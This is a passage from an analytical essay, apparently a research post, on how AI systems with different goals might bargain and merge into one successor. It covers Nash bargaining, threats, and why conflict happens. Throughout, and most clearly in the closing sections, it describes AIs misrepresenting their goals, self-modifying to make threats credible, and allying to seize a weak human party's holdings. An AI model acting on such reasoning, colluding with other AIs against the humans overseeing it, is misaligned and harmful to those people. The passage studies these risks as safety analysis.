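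Now suppose each AI's utility is the logarithm of its share, so every doubling of the share is worth the same amount. The successor maximises 0.6 ln *a* + 0.4 ln *b*. Giving slightly more of the resource to paperclips raises this sum at a rate of 0.6/*a*, and giving slightly more to thumbtacks raises it at a rate of 0.4/*b*. The sum is largest when these rates are equal, which happens when *a* = 0.6 and *b* = 0.4.

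| Share for paperclips | Weighted sum, linear goals | Weighted sum, logarithmic goals |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.46 | −0.87 |
| 50% | 0.50 | −0.69 |
| 60% | 0.52 | −0.67 |
| 90% | 0.58 | −0.98 |
| 100% | 0.60 | minus infinity |

The shares match the weights exactly because the utilities are logarithmic. If each utility were the square root of the share, weights of 0.6 and 0.4 would produce a split of about 69–31. Alexander's 60–40 mix therefore needs AIs with logarithmic goals, or an agreement that contains more than two weights.

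### Getting a fair division out of linear goals

The AIs could hold a lottery with a 60 per cent chance of building a pure paperclip maker and a 40 per cent chance of building a pure thumbtack maker. An AI with a linear goal values a 60 per cent chance of everything as much as a guaranteed 60 per cent of it, so both AIs do as well in expectation as they would under a 60–40 division.

The deal has to include the lottery, because a successor that maximised a weighted sum would have no reason to hold one. A commenter under *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* gave the example of six people who all want a slice of pie that they can't divide. The fair solution is to roll a die. But an agent that maximises expected utility never prefers a lottery to the best of its possible results, so if one of the six likes pie slightly more than the others, the agent will give that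 person the slice.

If the AIs toss the coin while each still controls its own resources, the loser may fight instead of accepting the result, like the country that lost the die roll in the earlier example. The AIs could more safely hand their resources to the successor first and have it toss the coin as its first action, because the loser would then have nothing to fight with.

The AIs could instead instruct the successor to spend a fixed share of the resources on each goal, such as 60 per cent on paperclips and 40 per cent on thumbtacks. This involves no gamble, so it also suits AIs that dislike risk, but it can be wasteful, as in the example of the two regions.

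The AIs might try to avoid the waste by giving the successor a utility function that favours balance, such as 0.5 ln *a* + 0.5 ln *b*, even though their own goals are linear. Harsanyi's theorem shows that such a successor will sometimes reject an option that both AIs prefer. Suppose a fifth of some resource is lost if the successor divides it. An even division then gives each side 0.4, while a coin toss for the whole resource gives each side an expected 0.5. Both AIs prefer the coin toss, but the successor rejects it because one side is certain to get nothing, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

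The AIs could also choose the successor's whole policy in advance, before they know which situations it will face. The case for this came out of an argument about the geometric result in the comments on *A fungibility theorem*. A critic pointed out that a group could use a bargaining rule that always gives Pareto-optimal results, yet no fixed weights would reproduce its decisions, because the weights implied by the rule would change with the available options. The reply was that such a rule is no longer Pareto-optimal once you average over the choices the group might face.

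An example in the other thread shows why. Two agents face three possible outcomes. Outcome A gives the first agent a utility of 0 and the second 4, B gives each of them 1, and C gives the first 4 and the second 0. They will have to choose either between A and B or between B and C, with equal probability. A rule that protects whoever is worse off picks B in either case, so each agent expects 1. A rule that maximises the plain sum picks A in the first case and C in the second, so each agent expects 2. Before they know which choice they will face, both agents prefer the sum rule, even though it will leave one of them with nothing.

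Linear goals therefore cause less trouble if the successor will face many different situations and neither AI can predict which ones will favour its own goal. But the agreement depends on what the AIs believe when they make it. A policy that looks Pareto-optimal today may not have looked so yesterday, a point that an addendum to *A fungibility theorem* credits to Dai and other commenters.

### The AIs that each need 60 per cent

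In a September 2008 message, Dai gave two examples in which rational AIs would refuse to merge into a rational successor. In the first, one AI wants to fill the universe with paperclips and another wants to fill it with staples. Each gets 1 unit of utility if at least 60 per cent of the accessible universe becomes its item, and 0 otherwise. At most one can succeed, and both fail if they fight a destructive war or take half each.

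A successor that maximised the sum of the two utility functions would get 1 for reaching either goal, so it would pursue whichever was more likely to succeed, even if the difference was tiny. If the AIs knew in advance which goal that was, the AI with the other goal would refuse to merge. Dai concluded that this AI should agree only if the merger gave it close to a 50 per cent chance of reaching its goal. The successor would then have to prefer an even chance of paperclips or staples both to certain paperclips and to certain staples, which violates expected utility theory.

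A lottery works here but a fixed division doesn't, because a 50–50 split satisfies neither AI and a 60–40 split satisfies only one. In a later version of the example, where the threshold is 90 per cent and each AI has a 30 per cent chance of winning a war, tossing a fair coin instead would raise each one's chance of success to 50 per cent.

Commenters disagreed about whether this solves the problem. One side pointed out that the AIs can agree on any point on the edge of the chart and use coin tosses to reach it, and that their successor is always an ordinary rational agent. The other side answered that the AIs settle the bargain themselves when they choose the odds, so the successor doesn't embody their joint preferences, which include a preference for a fair lottery. On this view, rationality is not "closed under bargaining", meaning that rational agents can reach agreements that no single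 rational agent would choose.

The first side's answer is enough to predict what a merged AI would do, because after the coin toss the universe has one AI with an ordinary goal. Dai concluded more broadly that we shouldn't expect standard decision theory to constrain AIs, and that AIs acting for groups need a wider idea of rationality. That conclusion is more convincing for a group that has to keep making joint decisions than for one that tosses a single coin and dissolves.

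### The safe and the cake

In Dai's second example, the AIs disagree about facts. They find an alien object that looks like a safe with a combination lock. A plaque says they can try to open it the next day, for $1 per combination. Each AI values the contents at 3 units and the best alternative use of the dollar at 2 units. Each is 90 per cent sure of its guess at the combination, but the guesses differ because the AIs started with different prior probabilities.

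If they stay separate, each will try its guess and expect 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 units, which beats the alternative. If they merge into an AI that averages their beliefs, that AI will give each guess a probability of 0.45. Trying a guess is then worth only 0.45 × 3 = 1.35 units, less than the 2 it could get elsewhere, so it won't try either combination. The original AIs can foresee this and would refuse to merge. Dai had proposed in July that the successor should combine its makers' prior probabilities, but this example shows that both AIs can prefer staying separate to merging with a simple average.

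Critch and Russell found a general solution to this kind of problem. In their example, Alice and Bob share a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each gets 0 units of utility from no cake, 20 from half a cake and 30 from a whole one. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Alice is 90 per cent sure it will be red and Bob is 90 per cent sure it will be green. If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when the cake is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27.

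No robot with fixed weights will do this. If Alice's weight is above two-thirds, the robot gives her the whole cake whatever its colour. If her weight is below one-third, it gives Bob the whole cake, and in between it cuts the cake in half. Critch and Russell also show that at the borderline weights, where the robot is indifferent between two of these options, it still can't give both people 27.

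Critch and Russell compare the better policy to a $100 bet between two people on whether Michael Jackson was born in 1958 or 1959. The answer makes no difference to anything else the two will do, but whoever is holding the money needs it to decide whom to pay.

Their main theorem states how a Pareto-optimal machine must settle such bets. At each step it maximises

*w*<sub>A</sub>*P*<sub>A</sub>*E*<sub>A</sub> + *w*<sub>B</sub>*P*<sub>B</sub>*E*<sub>B</sub>,

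where *w*<sub>A</sub> is party A's starting weight, *P*<sub>A</sub> is the probability that A's beliefs gave to everything the machine has observed so far, and *E*<sub>A</sub> is A's expected utility from the action, calculated with A's own beliefs. The terms for B work in the same way. So the machine never averages the parties' beliefs. It judges what is good for A by A's picture of the world, and it gives more weight over time to the party whose beliefs predicted events better. With equal starting weights, a red cake changes Alice's weight to 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's to 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Alice now has 90 per cent of the total, well above two-thirds, and gets the cake.

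In the proof, an imaginary coin with odds *w*<sub>A</sub> to *w*<sub>B</sub> decides at the start whether the world works as A believes, with A's utility function in force, or as B believes, with B's. A policy is Pareto-optimal for the two parties exactly when, for some choice of odds, it is the best policy for a single agent that doesn't know how the coin landed. As that agent gathers evidence, it updates its probabilities for the two outcomes by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities, and these become the new weights on A's and B's goals. The arithmetic is the same as if the machine were learning whose goals are right, but it isn't learning that, because the coin is only a device in the proof.

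If the parties have the same beliefs, their *P* terms are always equal and the weights never change, so Harsanyi's fixed sum is a special case. A fixed sum also results from treating differences in belief as differences in what the parties care about. Someone who thinks red is nine times as likely as green chooses as she would if she thought the two equally likely but cared nine times as much about what happens if the cake is red.

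Small disagreements in belief could add up to a large shift in the weights of a long-lived successor. Suppose two AIs, A and B, merged, and A gave each of ten independent events a probability of 60 per cent while B gave each 40 per cent. If all ten happened, the ratio of A's weight to B's would grow by a factor of 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58. If the sum included a human term that relied on human beliefs, while the other terms relied on the beliefs of superintelligences, the human weight would probably shrink as the evidence came in. An aligned AI with its own, better beliefs could prevent that.

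The theorem assumes that the parties know each other's beliefs and still disagree. Such disagreement may be rare among AIs that can inspect each other's evidence, in which case the weights would barely change. Critch and Russell also warn that this kind of contract works only if the parties are willing to uphold it after the bets have been settled. They had nations in mind, and hoped that jointly owned AI would be attractive enough to prevent an arms race. If the original AIs shut down after merging, the ones that lost their bets cannot break the contract.

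### Ngo's case against a single utility maximiser

Richard Ngo argued in 2025 that a coalition of rational agents need not become one agent with a summed utility function. In his example, Alice and Bob have utilities that are linear in cake. A successor agent that maximised a weighted sum of their utilities would give all the cake to Alice, give it all to Bob, or be indifferent to how it was divided and so easily swayed. If a coin toss decided who got all the cake, the loser would have a strong reason to abandon the deal. The underlying problem, he argued, is that nothing in the merged successor separately protects each agent's interests. Alice and Bob might want it to value fairness between them, but a weighted sum of their utilities can't include that.

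His other objection is that a weighted sum rewards lying, because agents usually have to ask each other what their utility functions are. A better arrangement would be incentive-compatible, meaning that each member does best by following the rules honestly. For example, two children can share a cake by having one cut and the other choose. Members of a coalition could also vote, divide up the types of decision between them, or take turns at random. Ngo suggested that members should bargain over procedures like these instead of outcomes, because they can't foresee every decision they will face. His broader theory, which he calls coalitional agency, is that agents consist of smaller agents that cooperate and compete. He described it as vague and tentative.

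The main reply in the comments used the chart of expected utilities. Two merging AIs should agree on a point on the edge of the achievable region on the chart, since otherwise another merger would be better for both. A merger reaches the edge by producing an agent that maximises a weighted sum of their utility functions, with a coin toss first if the agreed point is on a flat part. Most realistic goals are not simply linear in one kind of cake, so the edge will usually be curved and the AIs won't need a coin toss.

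Another commenter said that Ngo's example didn't take linear goals seriously. If Alice's utility is linear, she will accept a deal that gives her slightly more than twice as much cake half the time and none the rest of the time. Two equally strong agents might therefore build a successor that gives all the cake to whichever of them takes fewer resources to serve, and both would expect to gain.

Ngo answered that such a deal would encourage both sides to exaggerate how hard their goals are to satisfy, and either side to defect once it learned that it would get nothing. He also questioned whether Pareto-optimal outcomes are achievable. One Pareto-optimal arrangement is for Alice to make every decision while taking Bob's goals into account, but Bob has no reason to trust that she will keep doing so. Ngo wrote that countries accept the inefficiency of democracy for the sake of trust.

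Dai proposed solving the trust problem by having the AIs build the successor together under joint supervision. Ngo thought this worked only if the AIs have explicit utility functions, and saw a way to cheat even then. An AI could strengthen its negotiating position by claiming that it gets very angry when it doesn't get cake, then modifying itself to make the claim true. A commenter proposed basing the merger on each AI's original goals, reconstructed from records of its training, and added that a superintelligence would probably have a good idea of its rival's real goals anyway. Ngo doubted this, because an AI's ability to deceive grows along with its rivals' ability to detect deception.

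If AIs can verify each other's goals and build a successor they all trust, the Pareto frontier argument is correct, and they have no good reason to settle for anything but a weighted sum of their goals, with a lottery where necessary. Ngo's alternatives become attractive when verification fails. Whether a group of AIs would become a single maximiser therefore depends mostly on whether they can inspect each other and build such a successor, and only a little on the mathematics of adding utilities.

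### When every member gains

Ngo developed the idea more formally with Lee and Kondor in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2025). They represent an agent as a probability distribution over outcomes, which describes both what the agent expects and what it tends to bring about. The agent's utility for an outcome is the logarithm of the probability it gives to that outcome. They then examine when several agents can combine into one so that every member is better off than it was on its own.

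There are two obvious ways to combine the distributions. A linear pool takes the weighted average of the probabilities. This is equivalent to picking one member at random and letting it decide, much like the lottery before a merger. A logarithmic pool raises each member's probabilities to the power of its weight, multiplies them, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Taking the weighted sum of the members' utilities and turning it back into probabilities gives the same result.

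Suppose there are three possible outcomes. The first agent gives them probabilities of 8, 90 and 2 per cent, and the second gives them 2, 90 and 8 per cent. With equal weights, the logarithmic pool gives about 4, 92 and 4 per cent, and each agent's expected utility rises from −0.375 to −0.360 because the outcome they both favour has become more likely. The linear pool gives 5, 90 and 5 per cent, and each agent's expected utility falls to −0.417.

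Lee and colleagues prove that under a linear pool, no member can gain without another losing. The same is true of a logarithmic pool when two agents have different distributions over only two possible outcomes. With three or more outcomes, a logarithmic pool can make every member of some groups strictly better off. Other groups are incompatible, meaning that no choice of weights benefits all their members.

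These results don't show that incompatible AIs would refuse to merge. Lee and colleagues compare the pool with what each member would bring about if it acted alone, which for two rival AIs is like comparing the merger with total victory. Rivals would compare it with a war they might lose, and a merger can much more easily be better than that. The paper is mainly about how different tendencies within a single neural network can hold together.

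One of their theorems matters more for people who depend on an AI's goodwill. They show that an agent made up of smaller agents can gain by joining a group even though one of those smaller agents loses. So if an AI's concern for humans is only one part of its goals, the AI could gain from a merger that leaves this concern worse served.

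## How bargaining power sets the weights

Every pair of positive weights gives an efficient successor, so two AIs can't choose a pair on efficiency alone. Each wants a large weight for its own goal, and each can leave the talks. The weights they agree on depend on how well each would do without a deal and on how they divide what the deal saves.

Suppose A and B both want the same 100 units of some resource. A would win a war with probability 0.6, but the war would destroy 20 units and leave 80 for the winner. The disagreement point is then 0.6 × 80 = 48 units for A and 0.4 × 80 = 32 for B. Peace saves the other 20 units, so both sides prefer any split that gives A between 48 and 68 units to war. The odds of winning don't determine which of these splits they choose.

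### Nash's solution

The mathematician John Nash, in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), gave the best-known answer. He considered two rational bargainers of equal skill who know each other's preferences, and looked for a rule that picks one outcome from any set of possible deals, given the disagreement point. In the form that Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, gives them, Nash's requirements are:

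- The outcome is Pareto-optimal.
- If the two sides are in exactly matching positions, they gain equally.
- Changing the scale on which one side measures its utility makes no difference to the deal.
- If the two would choose a certain deal from a long list, they would still choose it after some of the other deals on the list became unavailable.

Only one rule meets all four conditions. It chooses the outcome with the largest product of the two sides' gains over the disagreement point, with each gain measured in that side's own utility.

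The proof starts by rescaling both utilities so that disagreement gives each side 0 and the outcome with the largest product gives each side 1. No possible deal can then have utilities that add up to more than 2. If one did, a lottery between that deal and (1, 1), with a small enough chance of that deal, would have a product above 1, but 1 is the largest possible product. All the possible deals therefore fit inside a larger symmetrical set whose upper edge is the line where the utilities add up to 2. In that larger set, the first two requirements force the choice of (1, 1), and the fourth forces the same choice in the original set.

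In the example, if both goals are linear and A gets *x* units, the product of their gains is (*x* − 48)(68 − *x*), which is largest at *x* = 58. A gets 58 and B gets 42, so each gains 10 from avoiding the war.

Under Alexander's 60–40 split, A takes 12 of the 20 units that peace saves. A weighted version of Nash's rule, which drops the requirement of equal gains in matching positions, can produce this split. It raises each side's gain to a power that represents its bargaining strength, and powers of 0.6 and 0.4 give exactly 60–40. But this counts the war odds twice, once in the disagreement point and again in the division of the savings. A simpler defence of 60–40 is that the two sides could act out the war without the destruction, which *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, a forum post about conflict between AIs, calls a "mock fight" deal. Both figures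 lie inside the range, so neither is irrational, and the AIs would have to agree on which principle to use.

Economists have also tried to derive Nash's solution from the way people negotiate. Nash's *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1950) did this alongside a second derivation from general requirements. In a later model by Ariel Rubinstein, two players take turns proposing how to divide something, and each rejection delays the deal. Kıbrıs reports that as the players become more patient, the deal they reach approaches Nash's solution. The player who minds delay more gets a worse deal. An AI that didn't mind waiting would have little to lose by holding out, but one that expected a rival to overtake it next month would be in a hurry to settle.

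### From the deal to the weights

If the possible outcomes are plotted by how much utility each party gets, the bargain selects a point on the outer edge of the plot, and the slope of the line touching the edge at that point gives the weights. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, recommends choosing the bargain first and deriving the weights from it. The paper is about cooperation between civilisations that can't communicate, but the argument carries over. The alternative is to put everyone's utility on a standard scale first, for example one on which all the utility functions have equal variance, and then add them up. Treutlein gives a two-player case where this leaves one player 1 unit worse off than with no deal while the other gains 3, so the first player would refuse.

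At Nash's solution, each side's weight is 1 divided by its gain, because maximising the product of the gains is the same as maximising the sum of their logarithms, and the logarithm of a gain rises at a rate of 1 over that gain. In the example, both sides gain 10, so their weights are equal, although A gets 58 units and B gets 42. With equal weights on linear goals, the successor is indifferent between all divisions, so A's greater strength must be reflected in either a fixed share of 58 per cent or a 58 per cent chance of everything.

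The result changes if B dislikes risk. Let B's utility be the square root of the units it gets, so that B needs four times as many units to be twice as well off. War still gives B 32 units on average, but B's expected utility is only 0.4 × √80, or about 3.58, the same as from getting 12.8 units for certain. If B gets *b* units in a deal, Nash's product is now (52 − *b*)(√*b* − 3.58), which is largest when *b* is about 30.5. B therefore gets over 11 units less than it would if it were neutral about risk.

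If both utilities are scaled so that getting nothing is 0 and getting all 100 units is 1, the weights that produce this deal are about 0.475 for A and 0.525 for B. B has the larger weight but gets less than a third of the resources. The larger weight does help B, which would get only 25 units with equal weights, but treating the weights as a measure of strength would wrongly suggest that B is the stronger side.

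### Rivals to Nash's rule

Economists dispute the last requirement most, that removing unchosen deals makes no difference. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, replaced it and got a different rule, which gives both sides the same fraction of the most each could have gained from any deal the other would accept. Their motive, Kıbrıs explains, was that a side shouldn't end up with less when new possibilities raise its maximum and leave the other side's unchanged, as sometimes happens under Nash's rule.

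Two other rules compare the sides' utilities directly. An egalitarian rule gives both sides the same gain in utility, and a utilitarian rule picks the outcome with the largest total. The table shows the result of each rule in the example, with each side's utility scaled from 0 if it gets nothing to 1 if it gets everything.

| Rule | B's units if B's goal is linear | B's units if B's utility is a square root |
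|---|---|---|
| Nash | 42 | 30.5 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 42 | 30.8 |
| Equal gains | 42 | 31.6 |
| Largest total | any division | 25 |

The results in the first two rows don't depend on how the utilities are scaled, but the others do. If A's utility were its number of units and B's the plain square root of its number, the equal-gains rule would give B 48.6 units. The utilitarian rule also ignores the disagreement point. If B had a 60 per cent chance of winning the war, it would rather fight than accept less than 28.8 units, but the rule would still give it 25. An arbitrator could use the rule to decide what to recommend, but strong parties wouldn't agree to it without some guarantee that they would do at least as well as in a war.

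Nash's rule and Kalai and Smorodinsky's differ by less than a third of a unit here, so B's attitude to risk matters far more than the choice of rule. The same pattern appears in Kıbrıs's main example, where the European Union and a country that wants to join it negotiate the tariff the country may charge, on a scale from 0 to 1. The country wants a high tariff. If neither side minds risk, both rules set the tariff at 0.5. If only the country is averse to risk, the tariff falls to 0.33 under Nash's rule and 0.38 under Kalai and Smorodinsky's.

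This gives B a reason to hide its aversion to risk. Kıbrıs notes that under Nash's rule, when each side's preferences over outcomes are known and only attitudes to risk are private, each side does best by claiming to mind risk as little as it plausibly can. B would get 42 units instead of 30.5 if A believed B's goal was linear. A could test the claim by offering B a 42 per cent chance of everything in place of a certain 42 units. An AI with a linear goal would value the two equally, but B actually values the lottery at only about 17.6 certain units, less than the 30.5 it would have got by telling the truth.

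### A party whose consent nobody needs

So far both sides have had to agree. Suppose a weak third party, H, joins them, and A, B and H expect 50, 30 and 2 units from a three-way conflict. That is 82 of the 100 units available, so a deal that includes everyone saves 18. If all three must agree, Nash's rule gives each of them 6 more than conflict would: 56 for A, 36 for B and 8 for H. H gets four times what it could win by fighting, because its refusal would lose the 18 units just as A's or B's would.

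Suppose instead that A and B can merge without H and seize H's holdings at a cost of 1 unit. They would then have 99 units, and Nash's rule would give A 59.5 and B 39.5. Both do better than in the three-way deal, so they have no reason to give H its 8 units. H can still offer not to resist, which would save the 1 unit that seizure costs. If the merged AI bargains with H over that saving, each side gets half, leaving H with 0.5 units.

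H's share fell from 8 units to half a unit because A and B no longer needed its agreement. Its strength in a three-way fight and the total resources stayed the same. If seizing H's holdings used up 9 units instead of 1, the same bargain would give H 4.5. H's share depends on how much damage it could do, or how much help it could withhold, once A and B act together. Humans would be in H's position if the AIs no longer needed their agreement.

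Nash's original model excluded this situation by assuming that nothing one bargainer does without the other's consent can affect the other's well-being. The philosopher Simon Goldstein writes in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that bargaining models do not apply at the opposite extreme, as with "humans who step on ant-hills", because the stronger side's losses from conflict approach zero as the gap in power grows. He therefore limits his analysis to AIs of roughly human power.

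Treutlein studies the same problem under the name of coalitional stability. A deal is stable if no subgroup could make all its members better off by leaving. In one of his examples, two players can each help a third a lot, but the third can do little for them. Everyone gets 3 without cooperation. Nash's rule gives the first two 4.33 each and the third 5.67, so the largest share goes to the player who contributes least. This deal is unstable because the first two can get 5 each by cooperating only with each other, which leaves the third at 3.

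In another of his examples, the outsider loses some of what it had. Two players pursue separate goals, which gives each of them 5 and happens to give a third player 15. The first two then find a joint project that gives each of them 8, and when they switch to it, the third player drops to 5. They didn't attack the third player, but it had depended on a side effect of their rivalry, as people would if they relied on AI systems to keep each other in check.

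Treutlein shows that at least one stable deal always exists if each player's total utility is the sum of what every player separately contributes to it and the players left out don't respond with threats. Such a deal can still treat the weakest player badly.

Nash's rule also depends on how many parties there are. If A entered the three-way talks as two copies, each expecting 25 units from conflict, four parties would share the 18 units saved. A's copies would get 59 between them instead of 56, and H would get 6.5 instead of 8. Treutlein sees some merit in this, since two players who share a goal arguably deserve more than a single player, and this is one of his reasons for preferring Nash's rule to Kalai and Smorodinsky's. But software can easily copy itself, so AIs would have to agree on who counts as a party before applying the rule.

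### Threats

With linear goals and 100 units at stake, Nash's rule gives A 50 units plus half the difference between what A and B each expect from war. In the original example that is 50 + (48 − 32)/2 = 58. Each side therefore gains from anything that would worsen the other's expected war outcome more than its own.

This gives the weaker side a reason to make war more destructive. Suppose B builds a weapon that would raise the damage from 20 units to 60. War is now worth 24 to A and 16 to B, and the split moves from 58–42 to 54–46. B gains 4 units even though war has become worse for it. If a war would destroy everything, the odds of winning would not matter and the split would be 50–50.

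B would spend up to 4 units on such a weapon, even though neither side expects to use it. A would then have a reason to spend on defences or better weapons of its own, and the two could waste much of what the merger was supposed to save. In principle they could avoid this waste by adjusting the split to reflect the weapons each side could build, without building them. But A would have to believe that B could build the weapon, and B would claim this whether or not it was true, so B might have to build the weapon to prove it.

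Nash extended his bargaining theory to threats in 1953. In Treutlein's description, each side first commits to what it will do if the talks fail, and the two then split the gains relative to those threats. In one of Treutlein's examples, two players would get 3 each without bargaining. The second player can threaten an action that would leave the first with −3 and itself with 2. Nash's split then gives the first player 2.5 and the second 4.75, so the first is worse off than if bargaining had been impossible.

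A threat like this has force only if the player would carry it out after the talks had failed, even though doing so would leave it worse off. Treutlein thinks people often can't make such commitments credible. He also suggests that rational agents should refuse to give in to coercion, in which case threats wouldn't belong in the disagreement point. But to refuse, an agent needs a view of what would have happened without the threat, and two AIs might disagree about that. For example, B could describe its weapon as a threat or as ordinary defence spending.

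AIs might be better than people at both making threats and resisting them. According to *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, an AI might have reason to rewrite its own goals, partly to threaten others and withstand blackmail. Rivals would gain nothing by threatening an AI that they could see would never yield. But if several AIs made themselves unyielding in this way and each also insisted on its own terms, they might fight even when those terms differed only slightly.

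A party can also threaten someone who is not in the talks. Suppose A cares somewhat about H, and harm to H would be as bad for A as losing 10 units. If B threatens to harm H should the talks fail, and could do so without losing anything itself, the value of war to A falls to 38 and the split moves from 58–42 to 53–47. Nobody harms H if A and B reach a deal, but A gets 5 fewer units because it cares about H, and H is in danger if the talks break down.

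### Why capable agents might still fight

The splits above apply only if the sides reach a deal. Private information and commitment problems, the two causes of war that Fearon finds convincing, can each prevent a deal.

In Fearon's model of private information, one side makes a demand that the other can accept or resist by force. A larger demand gains more if the other side accepts it but makes war more likely, so a side unsure of its opponent's strength will often accept some risk of war. The opponent's promises to resist don't help, because a weak opponent would make them too. In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister told Germany that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The German foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg", so the warning had little effect. Costly signals such as mobilising troops are easier to believe, but they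 can bring a war closer.

Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders thought they could almost certainly beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty. Japan had better intelligence about Russian weaknesses and an offensive plan based on it. Revealing this to the Russians might have persuaded them to compromise, but it would also have helped them defend themselves. Two AIs considering whether to inspect each other before a merger could face the same problem if what they revealed could help the other side win.

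Commitment problems can arise even when both sides know everything. If A's chance of winning rises to 0.75 when it strikes first and falls to 0.45 when B does, a surprise attack is worth 0.75 × 80 = 60 units to A and 0.55 × 80 = 44 to B. The total is 104 units, but there are only 100 to divide, so under any split at least one side would do better to attack. Fearon thinks such extreme cases are rare between states, and that an advantage from striking first usually just narrows the range of deals that will hold. AIs that could disable each other's datacentres within minutes might be closer to the extreme.

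The other problem is a change in the balance of power. Suppose everyone expects A's chance of winning to rise from 0.6 to 0.9 next year. A war next year would be worth 72 units to A and 8 to B, and Nash's rule would then give B 18 units. War now is worth 32 to B, so B will attack today unless A can commit not to use its future strength. In Fearon's account, a declining state fears the peace it would later have to accept, even if it doesn't expect to be attacked.

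A merger lets A bind itself, because it fixes the terms according to the parties' strengths when they sign. The timing therefore matters as much as the formula. Declining parties do best to merge early, while rising parties would rather wait and agree to merge early mainly to avoid being attacked.

Goldstein expects several of these problems to be worse between AIs and humans than between states. AI capabilities are hard to measure and can grow in sudden jumps, and the two sides may lack shared reference points, such as borders and civilian populations, that help human enemies agree on limits. His paper is about what could happen if AIs as powerful as humans had conflicting goals, and it offers no evidence of how often they would fight.

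*When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* (Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, 2022) sets out the conditions under which technical work could reduce conflict between AIs. Clifton adds that a conflict that is harmful to humans might do the AIs very little harm. In the example, if war destroyed only 2 units that A and B cared about but ruined everything H needed, A and B would gain almost nothing by avoiding it.

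According to the post on rationalist confusions, smart agents can still fight even if they would all have preferred a deal. The best strategy for an agent, given what it knows when it commits, can still lead to a result that every side regrets. In the running example, A could commit to demanding 67 units, which leaves B slightly better off than war would. If B gives in, A gets 67, and if B refuses, A gets 48 on average. This beats a safe 58 if A thinks B is more than about 53 per cent likely to give in. B can make the same calculation and commit to demanding 51. If both are confident that the other will give in, there is a war. Each wants to commit before it learns the other's demand, because after that it can only adjust.

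B could discourage unfair demands from A by adopting a policy of accepting them only some of the time. If B accepts a demand for 67 half the time, A expects 57.5, which is less than the 58 it could have had for certain. This works if A takes B's policy into account before making its demand, but it may not if A has already committed itself or sincerely believes that 60–40 is fair.

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has proposed a softer procedure, in which a side whose offer is rejected makes a series of further offers, each worse for itself and slightly worse for the other side too. The two sides' offers should meet somewhere short of war, and neither side gains by starting with a greedier demand. The post objects that an AI which expected its rival to back down completely might refuse to take part, since a rival who no longer feared war might also demand more. But it predicts that smart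 agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict. The disagreement is over how confident anyone can be in that prediction, and the arguments rest on models and thought experiments because nobody has observed superhuman AIs bargaining over high stakes.

### Power and moral standing

Kıbrıs points out that people use bargaining rules either to predict what two parties will agree on or, as an arbitrator would, to recommend what they ought to agree on. A merged AI's weights come from the first use. If H ends up with half a unit, that is because A and B would lose so little by ignoring H, whether or not H deserved more.

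Harsanyi's theorem gives the successor the same kind of weighted sum, but his argument for utilitarianism gets the weights from impartiality. His observer imagines having an equal chance of being anyone, and so counts each person equally. If H stood for eight billion people and each of them counted as much as A or B, H would have nearly all the weight. The formula doesn't show where its weights came from. Equal weights could come from a belief in equality or, as in the 58–42 deal, from a bargain between unequal powers with linear goals.

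Nash's rule also doesn't account for why a party's position is weak. Kıbrıs mentions a standard criticism that the rule treats two negotiations with the same possible utilities and disagreement point as identical, however much they differ otherwise. H might expect 2 units from conflict because it owns very little or because A would rob it, and the rule gives it 8 either way.

Some philosophers have nevertheless tried to base justice on bargaining. David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986) argues that moral rules are those that rational people would accept because everyone gains from cooperating. His rule for dividing the gains is close to Kalai and Smorodinsky's. He also excludes from each person's starting point anything they got by making others worse off, such as the proceeds of a war or a robbery. Part of his argument for why the strong should accept this restriction is that people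 have no reason to keep to terms extracted by force once the force is gone.

That reason doesn't apply in a merger, because the successor doesn't rely on H's later cooperation. A and B also don't need to keep H happy if they have already taken what it had. Gauthier accepted that his theory leaves out those who can't contribute to cooperation, including animals.

David Hume had described such a case in *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). He imagined rational creatures living among humans but too weak in body and mind ever to make people feel the effects of their resentment, however badly they were treated. Hume thought humanity would require us to treat them gently, but we would not "lie under any restraint of justice" towards them. They could own nothing, because they would keep their possessions only as long as we let them. He compared this with people's relation to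 animals. He added that Europeans had been tempted to see themselves as similarly superior to the peoples of the Americas, and had thrown off the restraints of both justice and humanity in dealing with them.

If AIs became powerful enough, humans would be in the position of Hume's creatures. His view leaves humans two hopes. The AIs may be kind, which in a merger means that some party's goals include concern for people. Or the AIs may not be as much stronger as they seem, just as the Europeans were not always as secure as they believed.

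Others deny that those too weak to bargain have no claim. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon asks which principles nobody could reasonably reject, and considers whether a trustee could object on behalf of beings that can't speak for themselves. A baby can't bargain, but a trustee can point out what a principle would do to it. This works for Scanlon because his test depends on reasons, which a trustee can give as well as anyone.

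A guardian can win a child's case in court because the state enforces the verdict, but A and B have no court above them. A trustee who only argued for H would therefore get no more than H's half unit. A trustee could bargain for H's interests as its own goal if it controlled enough resources that A and B would lose something substantial by excluding it.

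## Whether humans could join a merger themselves

Humans could join a merger if the AIs needed their agreement, but some of the best-known writers on the dangers of AI think superintelligences would never need it. In 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky published a long list of reasons to expect that AI much more capable than people would kill everyone. Item 34 describes a world with humanity and 20 superintelligences that have different utility functions. Yudkowsky thinks the "natural and obvious equilibrium" is for the 20 to cooperate with each other and not with humanity. The only reason he gives is that humans can't reason reliably about the code of superintelligences.

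The item is a single sentence, and even a reader who agreed with it doubted that it would convince anyone else. Thane Ruthenis (2023), in *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans*, and Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, have given fuller versions. Their combined argument has five premises.

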